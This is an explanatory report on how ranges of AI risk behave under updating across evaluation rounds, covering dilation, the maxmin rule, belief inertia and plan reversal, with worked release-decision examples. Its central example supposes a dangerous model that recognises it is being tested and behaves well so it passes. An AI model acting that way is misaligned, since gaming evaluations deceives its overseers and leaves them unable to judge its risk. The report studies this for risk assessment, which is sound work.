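# Dilation and Plan Reversal When Ranges of AI Risk Are Updated Over Rounds of Evaluation

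## Ranges of risk, the worst-case rule and decisions in rounds

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Analysts use the results to judge how likely a model is to cause serious harm once people can use it. They can give a single probability, such as 5 percent, or a range, such as 2 to 8 percent. When there is little evidence, a range avoids claiming more precision than anyone has, and decision theorists have worked out rules for acting on one. Those rules have odd consequences when the evidence arrives in stages. A new test can widen the range whatever its result, which statisticians call dilation, and a decision maker who guards against the worst case can abandon a plan it made before the test.

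### Why risk estimates come as ranges

Expert estimates of AI risk differ widely. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, cites a study in which two groups estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. A sceptical group put it at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25, which is 250 times as high. These estimates are for AI in general, not for a single model. After the groups spent eight weeks on each other's arguments, their estimates were 0.0012 and 0.20. Lohn suspects that loose vocabulary explains part of the gap, because one person may report how likely a catastrophe is while another reports how strong the evidence for it is. Still, a policymaker who has to act before the experts agree needs a way to represent their disagreement.

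Averaging experts' probabilities can contradict a point on which the experts agree. Suppose two experts agree that two safeguards fail independently of each other, but one gives each failure a probability of 1/3 and the other 2/3. The averaged opinion gives each failure a probability of 1/2 and both failures together 5/18, but independence would require 1/4. The arithmetic comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), which also describes the alternative of keeping both opinions and treating them as the members of a committee.

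A range can be appropriate even when nobody disagrees. Someone might put the chance of heads at 1/2 both for a fair coin with a hundred recorded tosses and for an untossed coin of unknown bias, but on very different grounds. Defenders of ranges would give the fair coin exactly 1/2 and the unknown coin the whole range from 0 to 1. Lohn argues that AI risk resembles the unknown coin because it involves more ignorance than randomness. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, similarly contrast AI with nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers can specify and bound the ways a system fails. Engineers cannot do this for frontier AI systems because these have general abilities and work in open-ended settings.

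Elsewhere a range is only a robustness check. An analyst may have a single best estimate and still rerun the calculation under other defensible assumptions to see whether the decision changes. The ends of such a range need not be anyone's opinion.

These uses are easy to confuse, and the width of a range does not show which of them produced it. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about whether a coin is biased towards heads or tails, the range is wide even though no evidence is missing. Ranges also cannot account for every kind of ignorance. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, point out that many harms from frontier AI have neither happened nor been imagined, and a probability can only be assigned to a specified event. A range of 2 to 8 percent therefore covers only the harms that somebody has described.

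### Sets of priors

Risk scientists often speak of interval probabilities, which *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) defines as statements that use a range of possible probabilities instead of a single value. The interval usually summarizes a more detailed set of possibilities, as an example from Lohn's brief shows. You have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The other three could carry anything, so the die has one, two, three or four stars, and the probability of throwing a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6.

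These four assignments form a set of priors, which contains all the probability distributions that a decision maker regards as admissible before the evidence arrives. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. For the star they are 1/6 and 4/6. A set with more than one member represents ambiguity, which is uncertainty about which probability is right. If someone shows you the three hidden sides, only one member remains and the ambiguity is gone, but you still cannot predict the throw.

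Lohn calls the same two numbers, 1/6 and 4/6, the Belief in a star and its Plausibility. These terms come from a neighbouring theory of evidence, and he warns that they are not always bounds on a probability. The warning matters when experts conflict. If two independent experts give a catastrophe probabilities of 0.15 and 0.20 and admit no ignorance, one standard rule for combining Beliefs returns 0.042. This is lower than either expert's figure because the rule treats each expert as separate evidence against a catastrophe. A set of priors containing the two opinions has a lower probability of 0.15 and an upper probability of 0.20. The rest of this report uses lower and upper probabilities in this sense.

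The range for one event leaves out some of the information in the set. Suppose an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. The probability of drawing blue ranges from 0 to 2/3, and so does the probability of drawing yellow. Yet every member of the set gives "blue or yellow" a probability of exactly 2/3, which can't be worked out from the two separate ranges. Sets with identical ranges can therefore change differently when updated on the same evidence.

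### The maxmin rule

The best-known rule for choosing with a set of priors comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. They start with a puzzle about bets on two urns. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and urn B holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. Correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. Many people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but they would rather bet on urn A. No single probability can explain this, because indifference between the colours in urn B implies that each has probability 1/2, which would make a bet on B exactly as good as a bet on A.

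With a set of priors the preference makes sense. If the probability of black in urn B could be anything from 0 to 1, the worst expected payoff of a bet on black is $0, and the same goes for red. In urn A either bet is worth $50. Gilboa and Schmeidler value an option f by its expected utility under the member of the set C that is worst for it:

V(f) = min { E_P[u(f)] : P in C }

Here u(f) is the utility of what the option yields and E_P is the expectation under the distribution P. The maxmin rule is to choose the option with the highest V(f).

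The main theorem in Gilboa and Schmeidler identifies the preferences that fit this formula. They must meet ordinary requirements, such as transitivity, and two special ones. First, mixing two equally good options must never make the result worse, so a person may prefer the mixture as a hedge. Second, mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome must not reverse the preference between them. Standard expected utility theory is stricter and requires this for mixtures with any third option. The theorem derives the set C from a person's choices, so C may differ from the range that a panel of experts reports. A risk assessor who puts the experts' range into the formula also assumes that the decision should guard against every opinion on the panel.

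Now apply the rule to a release. All the numbers in this example are illustrations, not estimates. A developer can release a model or hold it back. Releasing a safe model is worth 10, releasing a dangerous one costs 90, and holding is worth 0 either way. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected payoff of release is

10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p.

The value of release falls as p rises, so the worst case is always the highest p in the set. With a range of 0.02 to 0.08, release is worth 10 − 8 = 2 in the worst case, so the developer releases under the worst-case rule. If the range widens to 0.02 to 0.20, the worst case becomes 10 − 20 = −10, and the developer holds.

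In general, let release bring a benefit b if the model is safe and a loss c if it is dangerous. Under the maxmin rule, release is at least as good as holding exactly when the upper probability of danger is no higher than b/(b + c), whatever the lower probability is. This tolerance limit is the highest probability of danger at which release is still permissible, and here it is 10/100 = 0.10.

The reduction assumes that holding the model back has the same value whether or not the model is dangerous. Suppose the developer instead records the lost benefit as −10 for holding back a safe model, and scores the release of a safe model as 0. This leaves the difference between releasing and holding unchanged in both cases, so a decision maker with a single probability would choose as before, but a maxmin decision maker might not. If the probability of danger ranges from 0.02 to 0.105, the worst cases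 under the original scoring are −0.5 for release and 0 for holding, so the developer holds. Under the new scoring they are −9.45 for release and −9.8 for holding, so the developer releases. The examples below keep the original scoring, but anyone who sets a tolerance limit in practice has to decide how large a loss to assign to delay and when to count it.

### Updating the set after a test

A single probability changes by Bayes' rule. For danger D and test result E,

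P(D | E) = P(E | D)P(D) / [P(E | D)P(D) + P(E | not D)P(not D)].

Prior-by-prior updating does this separately for each member of the set and keeps all the results:

C_E = { P(· | E) : P in C, P(E) > 0 }

The new lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest values in the updated set. Economists also call the procedure full Bayesian updating, as in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021), and statisticians call it the generalized Bayes rule. A member drops out only if it gave the observed result a probability of zero, so one that gave the result a very low probability stays in the set.

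Suppose a test flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones, and these error rates are the same for every member of the set. The starting range is 0.02 to 0.08. A flag moves the lower end to 0.016/0.114, or about 0.14, and the upper end to 0.064/0.156, or about 0.41. A clean result moves the ends to about 0.005 and 0.019. The table adds a second test with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of the first test's.

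| Results so far | Lower probability | Upper probability | Choice at a tolerance limit of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0.080 | Release |
| Flag | 0.140 | 0.410 | Hold |
| Clean | 0.005 | 0.019 | Release |
| Clean, then flag | 0.035 | 0.134 | Hold |

The last row shows the effect of caution about the range. An analyst who started with the single probability 0.05 would reach about 0.086 after the same two results and release the model.

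### Rounds and gates

An evaluation round is one batch of tests on a model, after which someone decides whether to release the model, hold it, or add safeguards and test again. The range at the end of one round is the starting point for the next. A gate is a rule that permits the next step only if the assessed risk meets a stated condition. The idea is older than AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the usual sequence in risk management. An organisation first sets its criteria, then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and compares the estimate with the criteria. If the risk is too high, the organisation reduces it until it is acceptable.

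A gate built on the maxmin rule opens when the upper probability of danger is at or below the tolerance limit. A gate based on a best estimate or the middle of the range would sometimes lead to a different decision, as the last row of the table shows. Law and policy do not specify which rule to use. Jackson and colleagues note that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments from the Seoul AI summit all recommend assessments of systemic risk but leave the methods largely undefined.

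A developer with several rounds ahead can also make a plan, which specifies a choice for each possible result. Take the first test above and the plan "release after a clean result, hold after a flag". The plan earns 10 when the model is safe and the result is clean, and loses 90 when the model is dangerous and the result is clean. Its expected payoff is 9(1 − p) − 18p = 9 − 27p, which is 6.84 at the worst admissible p of 0.08. Always releasing has a worst case of 2, always holding is worth 0, and releasing only after a flag has a worst case of −4.84. The plan is the best of the four before the test, and it is still the best afterwards because it matches the recommendation in the table for each result.

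In this example, a flag widened the range, a clean result narrowed it, and the developer had no reason to regret its plan. In other cases, a test can widen the range whatever it shows, or lead a decision maker to drop its own plan. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) notes that the maxmin rule combined with prior-by-prior updating in general violates dynamic consistency, the requirement that a plan judged best before learning is still judged best afterward.

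## How a test can widen the range whatever it shows

The standard example of dilation uses two tosses of a coin. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) takes it from the statistician Peter Walley. Each toss on its own lands heads with probability 1/2, but the second may depend on the first, and nobody knows in which direction or how strongly. The probability p that both tosses land heads can therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2, and each value of p defines one prior in the set.

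Before the first toss, every member gives heads on the second toss a probability of exactly 1/2. That probability becomes 2p if the first toss lands heads and 1 − 2p if it lands tails. Both values range from 0 to 1, so either result turns an exact probability into total ignorance.

The reason can be seen from the two extreme members. At p = 1/2 the second toss always matches the first, and at p = 0 it always lands the other way. Once the first toss is seen, each hypothesis gives a definite prediction for the second, but the first toss is no evidence about which hypothesis is right.

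In general, write low(A) and up(A) for the lower and upper probability of an event A. A test dilates A when, for every possible result E,

low(A | E) < low(A) ≤ up(A) < up(A | E).

Both outer inequalities are strict, so after every result the new range extends beyond the old one at both ends.

### A test that a dangerous model may recognise

An evaluation of an AI model can have the same structure. Suppose, as an illustration, that the chance that a model is dangerous is exactly 10 percent. A safe model tests clean 80 percent of the time and is flagged otherwise. A dangerous model tests clean with an unknown chance q between 40 and 100 percent, because it may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave well. We will call this set-up the two-result test.

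For danger D, Bayes' rule gives

P(D | clean) = 0.1q / (0.1q + 0.72)

P(D | flag) = 0.1(1 − q) / (0.1(1 − q) + 0.18).

| Chance q that a dangerous model tests clean | Probability of a clean result | Danger after a clean result | Danger after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 5.3% | 25.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.82 | 12.2% | 0% |

A clean result turns the exact 10 percent into a range of 5.3 to 12.2 percent, and a flag turns it into a range of 0 to 25 percent. Both ranges extend below and above 10 percent, so the test dilates the probability of danger.

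In the last row, a flag proves that the model is safe, because only safe models can fail if every dangerous model passes. A clean result slightly raises the probability that the model is dangerous, because dangerous models produce clean results more often than safe ones do.

Under each member of the set, the probability of danger stays the same on average. At q = 0.4, there is a 76 percent chance that it falls to 5.3 percent and a 24 percent chance that it rises to 25 percent, which average to 10 percent. The average is also 10 percent in every other row, as it must be for any single probability. The upper probability can still rise after either result, because it comes from the member with q = 1 after a clean result and from the member with q = 0.4 after a flag.

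The doubt about q existed before the test but did not affect the probability of danger until there was a result to interpret. The statistician Constantinos Goutis made this point in his published comment on *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994). An exact probability for A does not guarantee an exact probability for A together with a test result, and on his reading dilation reveals imprecision that was already present.

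The example doesn't require unknown error rates. Suppose there are two kinds of dangerous model, one that tests clean 40 percent of the time and one that always does, and the only unknown is how common each kind is. The arithmetic is the same. Wasserman and Seidenfeld analyse sets of probabilities like this, in which a category has an exact probability but its make-up is unknown. They also show that dilation would be prevented there if everything in the category produced one possible result at least as often as anything outside it. If dangerous models of both kinds caused some unmistakable harm in 5 percent of tests and safe models never did, that result would raise the probability of danger to exactly 100 percent, so the test would no longer meet the definition of dilation. But a clean result or an ordinary flag would still widen the range, and an evaluator would nearly always see one of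 those.

### A necessary and a sufficient condition

Seidenfeld and Wasserman traced dilation to uncertainty about how the test and the event depend on each other. Their Theorem 2.1 gives a necessary condition for dilation when the set of probability distributions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. If a test dilates an event A, then for each result E the set contains a distribution under which A and E are independent.

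1. Dilation guarantees a member P with P(A | E) < low(A). Since low(A) is at most P(A), the result E lowers the probability of A under P. Hence P(A and E) − P(A)P(E) is negative.
2. In the same way, dilation guarantees a member Q with Q(A | E) > up(A), and the corresponding difference for Q is positive.
3. Now go from P to Q through their weighted averages. The difference changes continuously from negative to positive, so for some average it is zero. Because the set is convex, that average is a member, and under it A and E are independent.

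In the two-result test, the independent member has q = 0.8, which means a dangerous model tests clean as often as a safe one. The set is also convex, because averaging two members with the same 10 percent chance of danger averages their values of q.

Convexity matters in step 3. In *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, Stewart and Nielsen describe a set with only two members. The first gives some event G a probability of 0.1, the second gives it 0.9, and both treat a coin toss as fair and independent of G. Let A be the event that G and heads both occur or neither does. Both members give A a probability of 1/2. After heads, the first gives A a probability of 0.1 and the second gives it 0.9, and after tails these values are swapped. The toss therefore dilates A, even though A isn't independent of the toss under either member. A is independent of the toss under the equal average of the two,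 but that average isn't in the set.

Theorem 2.3 gives a sufficient condition for dilation. Suppose that each result E is evidence against A under some member with the lowest starting probability of A, and evidence for A under some member with the highest. Then the test dilates A. When E occurs, the first member's probability of A falls from low(A), so low(A | E) is below low(A). The second member's probability of A rises from up(A), so up(A | E) is above up(A).

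Every member in the two-result test starts at 10 percent, so each has both the lowest and the highest starting probability. A clean result is evidence against danger at q = 0.4 and evidence for it at q = 1. A flag is evidence for danger at q = 0.4 and against it at q = 1, so the condition holds for both results.

When the starting probability is exact, a test with two results dilates danger exactly when a clean result lowers the probability of danger under some members and raises it under others. The flag needs no separate check, because a member whose probability falls after one result must rise after the other. The disagreement can be tiny. If q ran only from 0.4 to 0.81, the test would still dilate, but the upper probability after a clean result would be only 10.1 percent. Knowing that a test dilates is therefore little help in judging how much it harms anyone's estimate.

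### When the starting probability is also a range

Doubt about which way the evidence points may not cause dilation if the range is already wide. Suppose one expert gives danger a probability of 5 percent and thinks that a dangerous model tests clean 70 percent of the time. A second expert puts these figures at 20 and 90 percent. Both accept that a safe model tests clean 80 percent of the time. A clean result lowers the first expert's probability of danger and raises the second's, so their range widens from 5 to 20 percent to 4.4 to 22.0 percent. A flag raises the first expert's probability to 7.3 percent and lowers the second's to 11.1 percent, so the range narrows. Adding all the weighted averages of the two opinions leaves these ranges unchanged and includes an opinion under which the test is uninformative. The set then meets the necessary condition for dilation, but it does not dilate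 because the range still narrows after a flag.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld work out this case for the set of all averages of two distributions that depart from independence by equal amounts. The test dilates A only when the evidence counts for A under one distribution and against A under the other, and the uncertainty about the dependence is large relative to the uncertainty about A itself.

The result changes if any starting probability can be paired with any value of q. With a starting range of 8 to 12 percent and q between 40 and 100 percent, a clean result gives a range of 4.2 to 14.6 percent and a flag gives 0 to 29.0 percent. Because the highest and lowest starting probabilities can each be paired with either extreme of q, the sufficient condition holds however wide the starting range is, as long as it excludes 0 and 100 percent. An assessor who collects opinions from a panel therefore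 has to decide whether to keep each panelist's starting probability and q together or to allow combinations across panelists.

In 2014, Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation* tried to close the gap between the two theorems with a condition meant to be both necessary and sufficient, but the attempt failed. Roughly, the paper claimed that a test dilates A if and only if, for each result E, E lowers the probability of A in every member that comes close to the lowest probability of A after E, and raises it in every member that comes close to the highest.

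Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, refuted the claim with two distributions over four states and their averages. In their example, the probability of A starts between 25 and 62.5 percent. One result moves the range to 5.6 to 92.3 percent, which contains the old range. The other moves it to 27.3 to 83.3 percent, which leaves out the lower end of the old range. The proposed condition holds for both results, but it doesn't guarantee dilation, because evidence can point the right way without moving the probability far enough. The distribution that ends at 27.3 percent started at 62.5 percent, so under it the second result was strong evidence against A, but not strong enough to take the probability down to the old minimum of 25 percent.

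In *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance* (2019), Pedersen and Wheeler acknowledged an extremal counterexample to their result and offered what they called a minor repair. The dispute does not affect the 1993 theorems. Wasserman and Seidenfeld had already given an exact condition for dilation in tests with only two results.

### Widening after one result only

A range can also widen in a much more ordinary way, after one test result but not the other. Suppose the probability that a model is dangerous is put at 5 to 20 percent, and everyone accepts that 50 percent of dangerous models and 80 percent of safe ones test clean. A clean result moves the range to 3.2 to 13.5 percent, narrowing it from 15 percentage points to about 10. A flag moves it to 11.6 to 38.5 percent, widening it to about 27 points.

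After a flag both ends of the range move up, and after a clean result both move down. Neither new range contains the old one, so this is not dilation. Everyone agrees on what each result means and which way to move. The flag in the first section's example widened the range of 2 to 8 percent in the same way.

Most of the apparent widening comes from measuring in percentage points. The odds of danger are P(D)/P(not D), and in logarithms Bayes' rule becomes an addition:

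log-odds after E = log-odds before + log [P(E | D) / P(E | not D)].

With agreed error rates, the last term is the same for every member, so a result shifts the whole range along the log-odds scale without changing its width. Here the upper odds are 4.75 times the lower odds before the test, after a clean result and after a flag, which is a constant width of about 1.56 in log-odds. In the two-result test, the width starts at zero and grows after either result because the last term depends on q.

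An evaluator who reports that "the range got wider" may mean either effect. Readers can tell which by checking whether the other result would also have widened the range.

### Sets that dilate easily and sets that never do

Analysts usually build a set of distributions by starting with one they trust and including every distribution near it. Whether the set dilates depends on how they define "near."

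A contamination neighbourhood is the set of mixtures (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the trusted distribution, Q can be any distribution, and ε, the share of contamination, is less than half. Wasserman and Seidenfeld report that such a set dilates A once ε exceeds a threshold, and that the threshold is zero if the test is independent of A under P, so any contamination then causes dilation.

Suppose that under the trusted distribution 10 percent of models are dangerous, and 80 percent of models test clean whether or not they are dangerous. With 5 percent contamination, the probability of danger ranges from 9.5 to 14.5 percent before the test. The range widens to between 9.4 and 15.6 percent after a clean result, and to between 7.9 and 28.8 percent after a flag. Dilation requires more contamination when the test is informative. If only 50 percent of dangerous models test clean under the trusted distribution,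 while 80 percent of safe models still do, the test dilates the probability of danger only when contamination exceeds about 35 percent.

A density-ratio neighbourhood of the uniform distribution limits relative differences instead, admitting every distribution whose densities at any two points differ by at most a fixed factor k. If A has probability a under the uniform distribution, its odds in the neighbourhood run from (1/k) × a/(1 − a) to k × a/(1 − a). After a result E, the same formulas apply with a replaced by the uniform probability of A given E. Dilation therefore cannot happen, because both ends move in the same direction and the width in log-odds stays the same, as it did for the test with agreed error rates.

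Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved that, among neighbourhoods of the uniform distribution that treat regions of equal size alike, only the density-ratio sets are immune to dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld conclude that the shape of the set matters, not its size. But an analyst can't choose the immune shape if it doesn't match the doubt they need to represent. For example, a set that fixes the chance of danger at exactly 10 percent and leaves q open is not a density-ratio set, and replacing it with one would change what the analyst claims to know.

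Adding independent fair coins to the model also removes immunity to dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that any set of probabilities with a genuinely uncertain event then dilates some event, much as in Stewart and Nielsen's example of G and the coin. But "G matches the coin" is a contrived event that is unlikely to matter to anyone's decision. Wasserman and Seidenfeld said they had no measure of how often dilation affects events of interest, and they advised their colleagues neither to worry about it for now nor to dismiss it.

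### Constriction and distention

Some tests are certain to widen a range, but no test with finitely many results is certain to narrow one under prior-by-prior updating. Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023) show this in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*. They call the reverse of dilation constriction, meaning that every result leaves the new range inside the old one.

The reason is again that a single probability must equal the average of its possible later values. If a member starts at the lower end of the range, its later values average back to where it began, so they cannot all be higher. After at least one result, the lower probability is therefore no higher than before. The same argument shows that the upper probability cannot fall after every result. Caprio and Seidenfeld construct an exception, but it requires infinitely many possible results and a range that excludes its end points.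 Constriction is also possible under some other updating rules, and *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) discusses it under the name contraction.

Good tests are still useful. A test that is right 90 percent of the time turns a range of 40 to 60 percent into 86 to 93 percent or 7 to 14 percent, depending on the result. Both new ranges are much narrower than the old one and lie outside it. The theorem rules out only a test that is certain to produce a narrower range inside the old one.

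Dilation concerns a single event, but an analyst may care about the whole set of opinions. Stewart and Nielsen measure the distance between two members of the set by the largest gap between their probabilities for any event. Distention occurs when the greatest distance within the set increases after every result. Either can occur without the other. In their coin example, the toss dilates A, but the distance stays at 0.8 after either result because the two members already disagreed that much about G. In another example, the distance grows from 0.1 to 1/6 after one result and to 3/28 after the other, but no event dilates.

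The two-result test widens the gap between the members with q = 0.4 and q = 1 whichever result it gives. Before the test, their probabilities for the joint event "dangerous and clean" differ by 0.06. Their probabilities of danger differ by about 0.07 after a clean result and by 0.25 after a flag.

### Repeating the test

More data seems the natural remedy for a wide range. Suppose the evaluator runs the two-result test in several rounds, and the results are independent once it is given whether the model is dangerous and what q is. The value of q is the same in every round. The odds of danger start at 1 to 9, and each clean round multiplies them by q/0.8. After n clean rounds the odds are

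(1/9) × (q/0.8)^n.

| Clean rounds in a row | Lower probability (q = 0.4) | Probability at q = 0.8 | Upper probability (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 10% | 12.2% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 10% | 17.8% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 10% | 25.3% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10% | 50.9% |

A perfect record moves the two ends of the range further apart. At q = 0.4, a dangerous model would almost certainly have slipped up in ten rounds, so the record is nearly conclusive evidence of safety. At q = 1, a dangerous model never slips up, while a safe model has only about an 11 percent chance of getting through ten rounds without a flag, so a cleaner record is stronger evidence of a dangerous model that recognises the test.

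Flags can't bring the upper probability below its starting value of 10 percent. Each flag multiplies the odds by (1 − q)/0.2, so five clean rounds and five flags give the highest probability at q = 0.5, where it is also 50.9 percent. The ten-round record that gives the lowest upper probability has eight clean results and two flags, the mix that a safe model produces on average. It leaves the upper probability at 10 percent and puts the lower probability at zero. Because the upper end hasn't moved, the ten rounds taken as a single test don't quite meet the definition of dilation. Pedersen and Wheeler call this weaker pattern near dilation.

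### The limit on a test that may be uninformative

In the middle column of the table, where q = 0.8, a clean round and a flag both multiply the odds by 1, so no record of any length changes the probability of danger under that member. Prior-by-prior updating also never removes the member, because under it no observed record has a probability of zero.

To state the point generally, let u be the upper probability of danger before testing. Suppose the set includes a member that gives danger the probability u and makes the whole record of results independent of danger. After any record R, this member gives

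P(D | R) = P(D) = u.

The upper probability after R is at least as high as the probability from any one member, so it is at least u. If the set allows that the test is uninformative, no record of results can bring the upper bound below its starting value. Likewise, the lower bound cannot rise if a member at the lower end also makes the record uninformative.

If the range runs up to 10 percent but the test is uninformative only under a member that starts at 6 percent, the upper probability may fall, but never below 6 percent, because that member stays there whatever the test shows.

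This limit needs weaker assumptions than dilation does. Suppose the evaluator is sure that dangerous models never test clean more often than safe ones, so that q lies between 40 and 80 percent. A clean result then can't raise the probability that the model is dangerous, and the test doesn't dilate. But q = 0.8 is still admissible, so after ten clean rounds the range is 0.01 to 10 percent. The limit applies whenever the evaluator can't rule out that the test is worthless, even if they don't suspect the model of gaming it.

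If separate evidence showed that q is at most 70 percent, ten clean rounds would bring the upper probability down to 2.8 percent. That evidence would have to come from models already known to be dangerous, or from some other check on the test itself, rather than from repeating the test on the same model.

Work on learning under ambiguity has found similar results for unlimited data. *Robust Data-Driven Decisions Under Model Uncertainty* (2022) recounts a theorem that Reshidi, Thereze and Zhang proved in 2020. A decision maker receives an endless series of signals, each equal to the true state plus bell-shaped noise of unknown variance. She starts with one prior over the states and updates it separately under every possible pattern of variances. In the limit, each updated distribution puts all its probability on a single state, but not all on the same one.

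In an extreme case, each prior in the set for the coin of unknown bias assigns all its probability to one fixed bias. A prior that fixes the bias at 0.3 still gives the next toss a 0.3 chance of heads whatever the earlier tosses showed, so the range barely changes. Philosophers call this failure to learn belief inertia, and *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (Hibshman and Weninger, 2021) lists it with dilation as a standard problem for sets of priors.

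The trouble comes partly from the updating rule and partly from the evidence. *Improving Robust Decisions with Data* (2023) points out that when the variances are unknown, the plain average of the signals still identifies the true state eventually, because the noise is unbiased. If the average signal is ambiguous, even this method may fail.

Both situations can arise in the two-result test. Suppose that 60 percent of the results are clean over a very long series of rounds. A safe model would have tested clean 80 percent of the time, so anyone who compares frequencies will conclude that the model is dangerous. Prior-by-prior updating leaves a range that approaches 0 to 100 percent, because under q = 1 the first flag proves the model safe, and the rule keeps q = 1 however badly it fits the record. If 80 percent of the results are clean, comparing frequencies doesn't help either, because a safe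 model and a dangerous one with q = 0.8 both test clean at that rate.

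## How a worst-case decision maker comes to reverse its plan

A wider range changes a release decision only if it moves the upper probability of danger across the tolerance limit. This can happen in the two-result test, depending on the payoffs. Before that test, the chance of danger is exactly 10 percent. Safe models test clean 80 percent of the time, and dangerous ones test clean with an unknown probability q between 40 and 100 percent. Suppose that releasing a safe model is worth 1, releasing a dangerous one is worth −8, and holding is worth 0. These payoffs, which are illustrative like the probabilities, put the tolerance limit at 1/(1 + 8), or 11.1 percent.

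Without the test, release is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1. Every member of the set gives this value, because q matters only if the model is tested. The developer therefore releases the model.

Now suppose the developer runs the test. If the probability of danger is p, release is worth 1 − 9p. A clean result leaves p between 5.3 and 12.2 percent, so release is worth about −0.10 in the worst case and the developer holds the model. A flag leaves p between 0 and 25 percent, so the worst case is −1.25 and the developer again holds the model. The developer can work out before testing that it will hold the model after either result, even though it would release the model untested.

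### The four plans

The developer could also choose a plan before the test by comparing the plans' worst cases. A model is safe and tests clean with probability 0.72, and it is dangerous and tests clean with probability 0.1q. Releasing only after a clean result is therefore worth 0.72 − 0.8q. The values of the other plans are calculated in the same way.

| Plan | Expected payoff | At q = 0.4 | At q = 0.8 | At q = 1 | Worst case |
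|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release whatever the result | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Release only after a clean result | 0.72 − 0.8q | 0.40 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Release only after a flag | 0.8q − 0.62 | −0.30 | 0.02 | 0.18 | −0.30 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best plan is to ignore the test and release. Randomizing some choices would not help, because at q = 0.8 the result carries no information. Any plan's expected payoff there is 0.1 times its overall chance of release, so no plan can guarantee more than 0.1.

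Most people would probably choose the plan in the second row. It loses the worst-case comparison because at q = 1 every dangerous model tests clean and is released. The winning plan is also uncomfortable, since it releases a flagged model that may have a 25 percent chance of being dangerous.

After the test, the developer abandons this plan whichever result it sees and never releases. Before the test, the original plan has an expected payoff of 0.1 under every member of the set, compared with 0 for never releasing. Once a result is known, whether release is worthwhile depends on q. After a clean result, release has a negative expected payoff only if q is above 90 percent, and after a flag, only if q is below 77.5 percent. No single value of q makes release a mistake after both results, but the maxmin rule uses the worst value for each result separately, which is q = 1 after a clean result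 and q = 0.4 after a flag.

A developer that foresees this compares a value of 0.1 without the test to 0 after it, and would give up anything worth less than 0.1 to avoid the test. The test therefore has negative value for it, even if running the test uses no resources. A developer that doesn't look ahead would accept the test intending to release, and then hold.

### Good's theorem and the step that fails

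This could not happen with a single prior. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected payoff and updates by Bayes' rule never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds forerunners of this result in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

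Evidence is free in this sense if looking at it leaves the payoffs as they were. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, point out that this excludes a friend's offer to tell you the end of the novel you are reading. They explain the proof by comparing two quantities. Someone who chooses an option a without the evidence can expect

max over a of Σ P(E) × E_P[u(a) | E],

where the sum runs over the possible results E. Someone who looks first and then chooses can expect

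Σ P(E) × max over a of E_P[u(a) | E].

The second quantity is at least as large as the first because, given any result, the best option is at least as good as the one the person would have chosen without looking. Averaging over the results preserves this inequality.

Bradley and Steele illustrate this with two urns, one holding ten black marbles and the other ten white. A fair coin selects an urn, a marble is drawn, and a bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The bet has an expected value of 1 for someone who doesn't know which urn the coin selected. Someone who finds out first can decline the bet when it is the white urn, which raises the expected value to 1.5.

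Good's result holds for each member of the set in the two-result test. A developer with the single value q = 0.4 would release only after a clean result and expect 0.40. With q = 1, it would release only after a flag and expect 0.18. With q between 0.775 and 0.9, it would release after either result, so the test would neither help nor harm it. But a developer that keeps all these values open would accept some loss to avoid the test.

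The averaging step is the one that fails for a set. With a single prior, the value of an option before the test is the average of its values after each result. With a set, the corresponding worst-case values satisfy only an inequality:

min over P of Σ P(E) × E_P[u(a) | E] ≥ min over P of Σ P(E) × min over Q of E_Q[u(a) | E].

The left side takes the beliefs after every result from a single member P, while the right side can take them from a different member Q after each result. For release, the left side is 0.1. The right side is a weighted average of the worst cases after the two results, −0.10 and −1.25, so it is negative whatever the weights.

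Part of Good's reasoning still holds. A developer that runs the test can plan to ignore the result, so the test never lowers the value of the best advance plan, which is 0.1 with or without the test. The developer loses because choosing the best option after each result no longer produces the best plan.

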